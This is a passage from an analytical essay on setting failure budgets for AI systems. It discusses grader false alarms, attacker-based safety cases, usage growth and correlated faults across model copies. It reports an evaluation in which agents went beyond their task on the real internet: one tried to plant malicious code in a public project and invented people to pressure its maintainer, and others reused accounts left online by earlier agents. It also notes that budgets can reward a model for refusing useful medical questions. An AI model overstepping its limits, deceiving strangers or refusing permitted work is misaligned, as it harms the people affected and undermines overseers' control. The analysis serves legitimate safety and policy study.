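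Such a conversation is a precursor, because the user may not believe any of it. For conversations with at least moderate potential, the grader therefore looked for evidence that the user had been misled or had done something they later regretted. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent messages the assistant had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found regretted or misguided actions of this second kind in 0.018 percent of conversations.

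These are the closest figures to rates of harm in any of the three sources, and they are probably too low. People who regret following a chatbot's advice seldom come back to say so, and people who still believe in the conspiracy would not express regret. A regulator also cannot calculate the probability of harm given failure by dividing 0.048 by 0.076, because some of the misled users were in conversations that the grader rated only moderate.

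The average also depends heavily on what people use the model for. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software, which made up roughly 40 percent of use. If programmers moved to a different product, the average rate would rise even though the model's behavior hadn't changed.

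#### Agents beyond their task

AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so its figure measures a grave breach of limits.

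The overall rate was 8 percent, but it varied widely between models. It was 21 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs), 3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35), and zero for the other five models (44 runs combined). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the 8 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many agents in offices would behave this way.

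Even here, the definition of failure depends on an unwritten expectation. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Few would dispute that inventing people to deceive a stranger was a failure. It is harder to say whether downloading a tool from an unapproved website is one, and a regulator would have to decide.

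### When false alarms outnumber failures

Nobody can read billions of conversations, so any count of failures in ordinary use will depend on an automated grader. Even a very accurate grader gives a badly misleading count when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a real failure, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it flags one real failure and about 1,000 false ones. A developer that counted every flag as a failure would appear to exceed a budget of 10⁻⁶ failures per conversation about a thousandfold, even though it met the budget exactly.

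The general formula is

flag rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

where r is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f is the share of innocent conversations that it flags. With the same grader and a true rate of one in 1,000, half of the flags would be real. The trouble therefore gets worse as the budget gets stricter.

In principle, an analyst could subtract the false alarms, but only with an extremely precise estimate of their rate, f. If the analyst estimates f at 0.1 percent and it is really 0.101 percent, the corrected failure rate is too high by 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the rate the analyst wants to measure.

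Human reviewers could check the flags instead. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the grader would produce about 2.5 million false alarms and 2,500 real failures, counting each message separately. If each check took one minute, the company would need more than 5,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. A second automated grader could screen the flags first. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 2,500 false alarms would remain, which is a manageable number. But both graders may well flag the same crime novel by mistake. If the second grader also flagged a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 250,000 would remain, or 100 for every real failure.

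A developer can also make the grader less sensitive, which cuts false alarms but misses more failures. OpenAI compares this trade-off to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Missed cases can be harmful. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on a system meant to warn the parents of teenagers at risk. Missed cases also make a dangerous model appear to stay within its failure budget.

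The rates in *Who's in Charge?* are high enough to tolerate moderate grading errors, but not large ones. The grader rated 760 conversations per million as severe for reality distortion. If it had wrongly given that rating to 0.05 percent of the other conversations, about two-thirds of those 760 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues compared the grader's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95 percent were within one step. That is good agreement for a survey of broad patterns, but less reassuring for a count of severe cases, because a grader that rates a moderate case as severe is still within one step.

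Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to users in distress were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. When clinicians disagree about roughly one reply in four, nobody can say whether the true rate of bad replies to such users is one in a million or two in a million. Better graders would not help until the clinicians agreed on a more precise definition of an acceptable reply.

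Budgets are much more practical for failures that leave a clear record. For example, a bank can tell from its logs whether an agent sent money to an account that nobody had approved, without having to judge the tone of a conversation.

### Ways to make the list manageable

#### A short list of disasters

A regulator could ignore most bad answers and define failure as one of a few terrible outcomes, such as a model-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people. Everybody would recognise such an event, so grader error would hardly matter.

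However, a list of outcomes doesn't include near misses. The malicious code in the AISI incident would not count, because the maintainer refused it. In aviation, a dangerous condition counts even if the pilots manage to land. An AI list would work better if it included recognisable steps towards disaster, such as an agent trying to plant malicious code outside its task. Even then, the list would leave out everyday harms, which may kill more people in a typical year than the disasters do.

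#### Severity classes

Aviation regulators sort failures by severity and allow minor ones to happen more often than severe ones. To do the same for a chatbot, a regulator would have to decide how severe the methotrexate answer is. If the regulator judged it by its worst plausible effect, it would be classed as a deadly failure, but so would almost any answer about drugs, wiring or mountain weather. Judging it by its average effect would class it as nearly harmless and overlook the danger to the patient with failing kidneys.

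Sharma and colleagues used a scale that grades the assistant's conduct, which is easier to observe than its effects. But the severity of the conduct can differ from the severity of its effects. Their mildest level of reality distortion includes failing to correct a mistaken statistic, which could kill a child if the statistic is a dose per kilogram of body weight. A severe lapse, such as confirming a belief in a government plot, might change nothing the user does.

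#### Separate budgets

A regulator could set separate budgets for wrong doses, poor replies to suicidal users and unauthorised payments, each with its own unit and grader.

The categories overlap, though. OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of distress, so a single bad reply could count against two budgets. The FAA warns that failure conditions classed individually as minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic together. Similarly, a model that slightly encourages a delusion and slightly discourages a visit to the doctor could stay within both budgets and still do serious harm.

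Separate budgets also create an incentive to refuse questions. A model can avoid stating a wrong dose by declining every question about medicines, but then it won't tell a worried parent to call an ambulance. The regulator would need another budget for withholding useful answers, just as a warning system needs separate limits for false and missed alerts.

#### A defined domain

The most complete remedy is to restrict the model to a narrow task. Suppose a hospital uses it only to propose weekly methotrexate doses for patients whose kidney results are on file, and a pharmacist approves each dose. Engineers can then list the failures, such as a dose that is too high, a dose for the wrong patient, or a daily schedule instead of a weekly one. The hospital can also base its figure for harm given failure on an estimate of how many errors the pharmacist catches.

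A narrow job also makes simple safeguards possible. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with simpler systems that check them, because engineers can't understand the inside of a learned model well enough to vouch for it. In the hospital, an ordinary program could reject every daily schedule and any dose above a fixed limit. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this strategy depends on well-defined safety requirements, since a safeguard can only stop errors it can detect.

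Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who found previously unrecognised hazards even in two narrow systems, one that monitors prescriptions and one that recognises faces for the criminal justice system. The hazards arose from how the systems fitted into the organisations around them. The hospital's budget would also cover only its own use of the model, which would still answer questions about methotrexate elsewhere, for people whose kidney results it does not have.

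### Harm without a failure

Some harms would not appear on any of these lists because no single use goes wrong. Suppose 600 residents each ask a model to help them write to the town council about the closure of a bus route. Every letter is accurate, polite and faithful to its sender's opinion, and any one of them might have persuaded the councillors on its own. But the councillors receive 600 letters that make the same arguments in the same order, conclude that a machine wrote them, and stop reading, so the residents lose their influence.

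A failure budget is useful because a developer can meet it by failing less often. An analyst could divide the damage by 600 and assign an equal share to each letter, but the developer would still have no failures to prevent.

Other harms build up within one person's life. Sharma and colleagues argue that letting an assistant make one personal decision may be trivial, but doing so for years can leave people in circumstances they would not have chosen. They could not observe this in their study because, for privacy reasons, they examined each conversation in isolation. They also summarise Kulveit and colleagues' fear that people will lose influence over the economy and culture as AI systems gradually replace them in both. That could happen even if every system did its job well.

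Complaints are unlikely to reveal such harms early. In feedback that Claude users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Their share of the feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues caution that the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. To detect slow harms, a regulator would have to follow the same people over several years and compare them with people who use AI less. If it found harm, it could restrict certain products or limit their total use, but lowering the permitted failure rate per query would not help.

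## Does the division hold when some users try to cause failures?

The division does not hold for harm that people cause on purpose. A failure rate per query applies to the queries people happen to send, but attackers look for the ones most likely to make the model fail. The harm depends on the number, skill and persistence of the attackers, and hardly at all on the total number of queries. Researchers have built models that count attackers instead, but many of the numbers in them rest on judgement.

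### What an attacker does to a failure rate

In ordinary use, the failure rate is a weighted average:

failure rate = Σ q(x) · f(x)

Here x is a kind of query, q(x) is its share of all queries, and f(x) is the chance that the model fails on it. A developer can estimate the average chance of failure by sampling real traffic, as long as the shares stay roughly the same. Kläs and colleagues' defence of failure probabilities for learned software relies on this. An attacker changes the shares by searching for a query with a high f(x), however rare in ordinary use, and sending it.

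Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one ordinary query in a billion. Somebody who sent 10,000 queries drawn at random from ordinary traffic would have a one in 100,000 chance of getting that help. An attacker who finds queries that work one time in 10,000 has about a 63 percent chance after the same number of tries (1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from failed attempts, and one who succeeds can tell others how.

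People other than users can also attack an AI system. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) warns that any input from a third party makes an AI system's behaviour untrustworthy, and recommends assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. An agent that reads a company's incoming mail takes in text from strangers, so a regulator who counted only hostile users would miss some attackers.

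Existing failure targets mostly don't account for users who try to cause failures. The EU's suggested limit for driverless vehicles is based on road accidents, and Levy and Perl leave attackers out of their certificate. Leaving them out is sensible for an automatic brake, which has to cope mainly with glare and dirt, but for a chatbot it excludes many of the disasters that a tolerable total risk is supposed to cover.

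### Harmless traffic lowers the rate but not the harm

Suppose a model answers a trillion queries a year, roughly ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, and a failure means giving out instructions for a serious attack. In ordinary use the model fails on one query in a billion, or 1,000 times a year, and the people who receive the instructions never wanted them and ignore them. A thousand attackers also use the model, and each gets a set of instructions after 10,000 tries. Their ten million queries are only one in 100,000 of the total, but they produce as many sets of instructions as all the other queries combined.

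| What changes | Failures in ordinary use | Attackers who succeed | Failures per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Harmless use grows tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The number of attackers grows tenfold | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Somebody shares a method that works within ten tries, and 50,000 people use it | 1,000 | 50,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

When harmless use grows tenfold, the measured rate falls by almost half, although just as many attackers succeed. A developer required to keep the rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ could therefore comply by offering a popular homework helper for free. In the last row, fifty times as many attackers succeed as in the first, but the model still fails on only about one query in 20 million.

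The basic formula can still give the right total if the regulator also recalculates harm given failure. If one successful attacker in a hundred carries out an attack, there are ten attacks a year. Harm given failure, averaged over all failures, is then 0.5 percent in the first row and 0.09 percent in the second. But to calculate those averages, the regulator has to know how many attackers succeed, and with that number it can calculate the harm directly, without the rate per query.

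### A safety case that counts attackers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed alternative. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer trains it to refuse such requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and bans suspicious accounts. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

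The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with it. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The published formula for the first case uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

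Experts on the threat estimate most of these quantities, but the developer estimates the effect of the safeguards from tests. The developer pays skilled testers to get a set of harmful requests answered and records how long they take. It uses a separate test to estimate how long account bans would delay an attacker. The developer then shifts the success curve later by the resulting delay. If a novice needs one month with an unprotected assistant to reach a given chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes five more months, the novice reaches that chance after six months.

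In this invented example, novices make 40 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people.

| Time the novice will spend | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 6 months | 8 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 4 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 28 | 268 | 48 |

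The unprotected assistant adds 240 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards cut that to 20. The safeguards can do this without being unbreakable, as long as breaking them takes more time than most novices are willing to spend. Harmless queries don't enter the calculation, so the homework helper would make no difference.

The estimate can go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the safety case, expects new ways round safeguards to emerge after release and more people to try them. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to keep its testers working throughout deployment, and to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. They simulated a method suddenly appearing that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because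 attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A one-month response was therefore fast enough.

The one-month figure is arbitrary, and a month would be far too long if an attacker could do the damage in a few days. In the invented example, one month without working safeguards adds 20 expected deaths, as many as a whole year with them. The developer's response time can therefore matter as much as how well the safeguards work on the day of release.

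Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. One such assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although a helpful assistant might lead more people to try. The argument also requires experts to conclude that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices, and only along one known route. A developer could use pessimistic estimates for what it doesn't know, but then it might restrict a useful product because of a very small danger.

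### Estimates for cyberattacks and biological weapons

There is more data on cybercrime than on most kinds of misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated the expected yearly damage from each type by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Because the factors are multiplied, if AI raised each one by half, expected damage would grow about fivefold.

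Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove the increase in all seven. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, probably in part because they used language models in place of experts for most of the estimates. The models gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which cut off some of the high values and lowered the average.

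Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The language models' estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language models' estimate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) similarly reports that language models matched human experts on probabilities but diverged from them on the number of attackers and of attempts per attacker. Language models and experts therefore agree least on the quantities that are needed to model attackers but not to model random failure.

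According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method behind the nine models, the ranges around these estimates show how unsure the experts are about a quantity, not how much it naturally varies. A regulator therefore can't use them to estimate the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get past a developer's safeguards, so their results resemble the "unprotected" column in the table above. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

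In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also accounted for how a developer releases its model. They considered Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs. They estimate that offering such a model to anyone through a public service would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what the public service gives them.

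The $1 billion comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to a single incident, while the estimate is a yearly sum of mostly small crimes. The estimate also scales with the total cost of cybercrime without AI, which is assumed to be $500 billion a year but could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone would put the added damage between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining inputs themselves, including how much each form of release reduces attackers' access, and they count no benefit from AI that helps defenders. The only numerical conclusion they stand by is that public access would exceed $1 billion across the whole range. This conclusion is more robust than the headline figure, but it still depends on their inputs.

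About 73 percent of their estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, and a statistical approach may work better for these than for rare attacks. Burglars choose which houses to rob, yet insurers can price burglary coverage because the number of burglars and their methods change slowly. The FBI recorded 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. Many victims never complain, but a regulator could still track these totals from year to year and tighten the rules if the totals rose. It would have no such data for attacks that have never happened, and last year's total would be a poor guide if criminals suddenly gained a much better method.

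For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any figure. They describe an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed. A language model mainly supplies information, while some stages depend on materials and practical skill. If an attacker already has a 50 percent chance of getting through a stage, perfect advice on that stage can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. But an attacker may have several ways through a stage, and an analyst who considers only one will underestimate the chance of getting through.

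### Limits per attacker or per unit of effort

A regulator could set the budget per attempt instead of per query. If it tolerates 20 added deaths a year in the example with 40 attempts, the calculation is

20 / (40 × 1,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The assistant may therefore raise the average chance of success by at most one in 2,000 per attempt. The protected version in the table just meets this limit. The limit doesn't loosen when harmless traffic grows, and it tightens when attacks become more frequent. Testers can't observe a change of one in 2,000 directly, but they can measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Accidental failures, such as wrong drug doses, would still need their own budget.

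Some developers already describe dangerous capabilities in terms of an attacker's resources. Stelling and colleagues quote one policy's threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure after spending three months and $1 million on computing. The threshold specifies skill, time and money, but it includes no number for "substantial" and no estimate of how many such people exist.

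The number of attackers is the hardest input to estimate. Criminals don't report how many of them there are or how often they fail, and Murray and colleagues found that available figures for the same quantity often differ widely. If the true number of attempts in the example were 400, the budget would have to be ten times stricter.

A budget per month of attacker effort would avoid counting people, but it would treat two groups as equally dangerous whenever their months add up to the same total. With the safeguards in the table, 120 novices who each spend one month achieve nothing. Ten novices who each spend a year also put in 120 months, but in their case the assistant adds 50 expected deaths.

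The first person to get past the safeguards may need six months, but publishing the method could let a thousand others do it in an afternoon each. The testers' figure of six months then describes only how long it takes to discover the method. A developer can restore the barrier by fixing the weakness, so a budget per attacker makes sense only together with a limit on how long a known weakness may stay open.

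Automation weakens the link between effort and people. Jackson and colleagues note that established methods for estimating cyber risk assume human attackers with relatively stable characteristics. Once agents can run attacks on their own, Anterola and colleagues suggest, the number of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are. A regulator could measure effort in computing instead of hours. But success on the simulated network attack kept rising as agents received more computing, so a limit would have to state the amount of computing. An amount in dollars would become outdated as computing got cheaper.

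All these limits depend on the developer controlling the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can then run a copy on their own machines. Users can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. The developer can't count queries, ban accounts or repair a weakness in copies it doesn't run, so the one-month response is no longer possible. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow for the possibility that attackers have more access to an openly released model than to a public service, and Clymer and colleagues leave open weights out of their safety case.

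A budget per attacker can still apply to such a model, but the developer would have to meet it without relying on safeguards. In the invented example, there would be 240 added deaths a year instead of 20. The developer might argue that an open model also helps people defend themselves, such as by finding and fixing flaws in their software. ekr adds that open models from trusted developers reduce the risk from malicious ones. A regulator that accepted these arguments would need an estimate of the deaths prevented to subtract from the 240.

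## What happens when use keeps growing and copies fail together?

If a society tolerates a fixed amount of harm per year, the failure budget per use has to shrink as fast as use grows. Regulators in other fields have mostly avoided shrinking theirs. As use grows, more copies of the same model also run at once, and those copies share the same faults. Shared faults don't change the average number of failures, but they can cause a thousand years' worth of failures to happen in a single year.

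### Growth under a fixed budget

As in the stove example, tenfold growth in use means ten times as many deaths unless the permitted failure rate falls to a tenth. If use of a model doubles every year, its failure rate per query must fall about a thousandfold over ten years to keep the total steady.

Aviation kept its limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, although airlines fly far more hours than they did in the 1960s. In 1997 a White House commission on aviation safety cited a Boeing forecast that, at the existing accident rate, growing traffic would eventually lead to an airliner crash somewhere in the world almost every week. The commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators then worked on the most common causes of crashes, such as crews flying working airplanes into the ground, and fatal accidents in the United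 States became much rarer.

The aviation industry therefore dealt with growth by making flying safer in general, without tightening the budget for each failure condition. It could do this because investigators had many crashes to learn from. AI developers could reduce wrong drug doses in the same way, but they can't learn from past cases of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### One in 10,000 per satellite

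Satellites falling back to Earth are a closer parallel, because their numbers have grown about as suddenly as the use of AI. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that a re-entering object should have less than a one in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing somebody on the ground. The Federal Communications Commission now applies this limit to each American commercial satellite separately. If every satellite were at the limit, 50 re-entries a year would cause one casualty every 200 years on average. With 5,000 re-entries a year, there would be one every two years, even though every operator had met the limit.

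The FAA's report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), put the expected number of casualties on the ground at 0.072 in 2021 and forecast 0.61 for 2035 if companies complete the twelve large constellations they had proposed by March 2021. SpaceX's Starlink satellites would account for over 85 percent of the 2035 risk on the ground and in the air.

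SpaceX says these satellites burn up completely, and the FAA agrees that the risk would hardly rise if that is true. Tesla North's *SpaceX Challenges FAA Report on Falling Debris Risks from Satellites* (2023) quotes a letter in which a SpaceX engineer called the analysis "deeply flawed". The Aerospace Corporation, which did the calculations, told KTVZ that it was in contact with SpaceX to review and update the data. The forecast may well be too high, but limiting the risk from each satellite still doesn't cap the total risk.

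An uncapped total can still be small. Among eight billion people, 0.61 casualties a year is a risk to each person of about one in 13 billion, far below the one in a million that many regulators allow. A regulator therefore has reason to act here if it wants to cap the total, but not if it cares only about individual risk.

When the FCC asked for comments on a cumulative limit, operators that had or might build large constellations preferred the per-satellite limit, while the other commenters preferred a cumulative one. The FAA lists practical questions that a yearly cap would raise. Regulators could give the allowance to whoever applied first, split it equally among the year's applicants, or use a rolling average. They would also have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year of its launch or the year of its re-entry, which is hard to forecast.

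An AI regulator would face the same questions. If it handled applications in the order they arrived, a developer that released a popular model in January could use up the year's risk allowance before a competitor released a safer one in June. A national regulator may also have no authority over a model that a foreign company runs abroad, just as the FAA has none over foreign companies that launch from other countries.

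### Ways to hold down the total

#### A cap on use

The EU limits driverless vehicles to 1,500 new registrations per vehicle type per year. In 2022 the European Commission planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. But when it amended the rules in March 2026, it was ready to lift the cap only for vehicles that park themselves, and it left the cap in place for robotaxis and shuttles.

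If 1,500 vehicles each drive 4,000 hours a year, they drive six million hours in total and would cause 0.6 deaths a year at the EU's suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. But the cap of 1,500 applies to each year's new registrations, so after five years one type could have 7,500 vehicles on the road and cause three deaths a year. Ten such types could cause thirty deaths a year. The cap slows the growth of the risk but doesn't set a maximum. It wasn't meant to, because it belongs to a scheme that exempts vehicles built in small numbers from some of the usual approval rules.

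A regulator could cap total queries or agent-hours instead, and a company that runs its own model could easily show that it complied. The company would have to turn some users away, and it would probably keep those who pay most rather than those who benefit most. A regulator could not enforce such a cap on a model whose weights anyone can download.

#### Staged release

A developer can offer a new model to 1 percent of its users, look for failures, and then offer it to everyone. If a fault makes the model fail once in a million uses, ten million early uses would produce about ten failures, whereas a billion uses would produce about 1,000. The developer therefore has a good chance of finding the fault while the damage is small. But early users may never trigger a fault, or its effects may take years to appear. Staged release also doesn't prevent failures that the developer already knows about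 and accepts. Once everyone has the model, the number of these failures still depends on the failure rate and the amount of use.

#### A budget that shrinks with use

The regulator could recalculate the budget every year. If use of a model doubled, its developer would have to halve the failure rate per use, even though the regulator had approved the same model a year earlier. The developer might have to withdraw the riskiest features just as people came to rely on them.

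To avoid this, the regulator could ask the developer to forecast its use and meet the failure budget for that much use from the start. The developer would need fresh approval to exceed its forecast. Combining a budget per use with a cap on use is probably the most workable way to keep the total risk within a yearly limit, at least for models that a company runs itself.

#### Error budgets in software

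Engineers who run large online services use an "error budget", a practice that Google popularised. A team might aim for 99.9 percent of requests to succeed each month. The remaining 0.1 percent is its budget, so a service that receives 100 million requests a month may fail on 100,000 of them. If the service fails more often, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until it meets the target again.

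The team agrees in advance on what will happen when the budget runs out, so nobody has to argue about it during a crisis. But the budget is a share of requests, so the number of permitted failures grows with use. To cap the total, an AI regulator would need a fixed count, such as 20 unauthorised payments per quarter.

A freeze on changes would also be too weak. It makes sense for outages, because changes cause many of them, but a model with a systematic fault keeps failing until somebody repairs it or restricts its use. An error budget is useful only if failures are small enough to count one by one, because a single catastrophe would use up the whole budget before anyone could react.

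### The same average with a much worse year

Suppose people use a model a billion times a year and it fails, on average, once in a billion uses. If the failures are independent, the number of failures in a given year will be close to one. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a hidden fault that makes it fail once in a million uses, and that otherwise it never fails. The average failure rate is the same, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹, but now there will most likely be no failures at all, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 1,000 failures a year.

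| | Independent failures | A possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | About 32 |

The expected number of failures equals exposure times the average rate whether or not the failures are independent, so the basic formula for a failure budget gives the right average in both cases. A regulator that checks only the average would treat a model whose copies fail together as being as safe as one whose failures are independent, although the first might fail about 1,000 times in a single year.

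A fault stays in a model until somebody repairs it, so a particular model's bad years aren't offset by good ones. Among 1,000 such models, 999 never fail and one fails about 1,000 times a year.

For shared faults, the number of new models matters more than the number of queries. If developers release ten models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault, society should expect a faulty one about once a century. Growth in use doesn't make faulty models more common, but it makes each one more harmful. A regulator could therefore limit the probability of a serious fault per model released, as well as the failure rate per query.

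The average harm can also rise if failures do more damage when they happen together. A hospital can treat one poisoned patient a week, but not a thousand on the same day. Harm given failure then depends on how many other failures happen at the same time, so a single average value for it is not enough in the formula.

### Why copies share faults

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so the same input gives them the same probability of failing. If an unusual abbreviation makes one copy confuse micrograms with milligrams, other copies will tend to make the same mistake for any patient who types that abbreviation.

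A second copy is therefore a poor backup. Suppose a model fails on one question in 1,000. If failures were random, two copies would both fail on the same question one time in a million. If the failures come from questions the model always gets wrong, both copies fail one time in 1,000, so the second copy adds no protection. Under aviation's rule on independence, all the copies would count as a single component.

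There is some evidence that faults don't spread from one question to the next. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model gets right or wrong together, as it might if they all required the same knowledge it lacked. Ali detected no such groups when drawing one model's answers independently, but they appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's chance choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

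A model that gives a wrong answer about one drug therefore won't necessarily give wrong answers about related drugs. But users of a commercial chatbot do share a prompt, because the company usually puts the same hidden instructions before every conversation. One badly written line there could cause failures on many unrelated questions at once.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Society could spread its use of AI over several models. If ten models each served a tenth of the users, and each had its own 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, the chance that at least one was faulty would rise to about 1 in 100. But a fault in one model would cause about 100 failures instead of 1,000. The average number of failures would stay the same, but the worst year would be much milder, as long as the models didn't share faults.

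Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong answers that would tempt people too.

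*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a comparison with people. The forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This matters when somebody averages several forecasts to cancel out their errors. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, then

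variance of the average = variance of one forecast × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging three independent forecasts cuts the variance by 67 percent. If the correlation between forecasts is 0.2, the cut is 53 percent, and if it is 0.77, the cut is only 15 percent.

Experiments with software come closer to a failure budget, because they count how often programs fail together. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous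 parts of the specification.

Ron and colleagues also let three programs vote on each answer. This cut the average number of failures about threefold, from 387 to 131 per million tests. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut it several hundredfold, to less than one. Voting was still useful, since about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed in the tests.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Votes among three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the votes achieved less than 30 percent. Using different models helps, but an engineer who multiplies their failure rates will greatly underestimate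 how often they fail together.

Better models may make this worse. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the errors of two strong models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. Real markets have features that could strengthen or weaken the effect. If it holds elsewhere, each model could fail less often while a larger share of the remaining failures happen together.

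In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider areas such as hiring and lending, and conclude that the common objections to depending on one algorithm either fail or are not decisive. They doubt, for instance, that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen at random. But some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models agreed because they were accurate.

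A single model also has a practical advantage, because one repair fixes every copy. This is a good argument for using one model when failures are small and quickly noticed, but a weaker one when a disaster could happen before anyone can make the repair.

### The attack on Hugging Face

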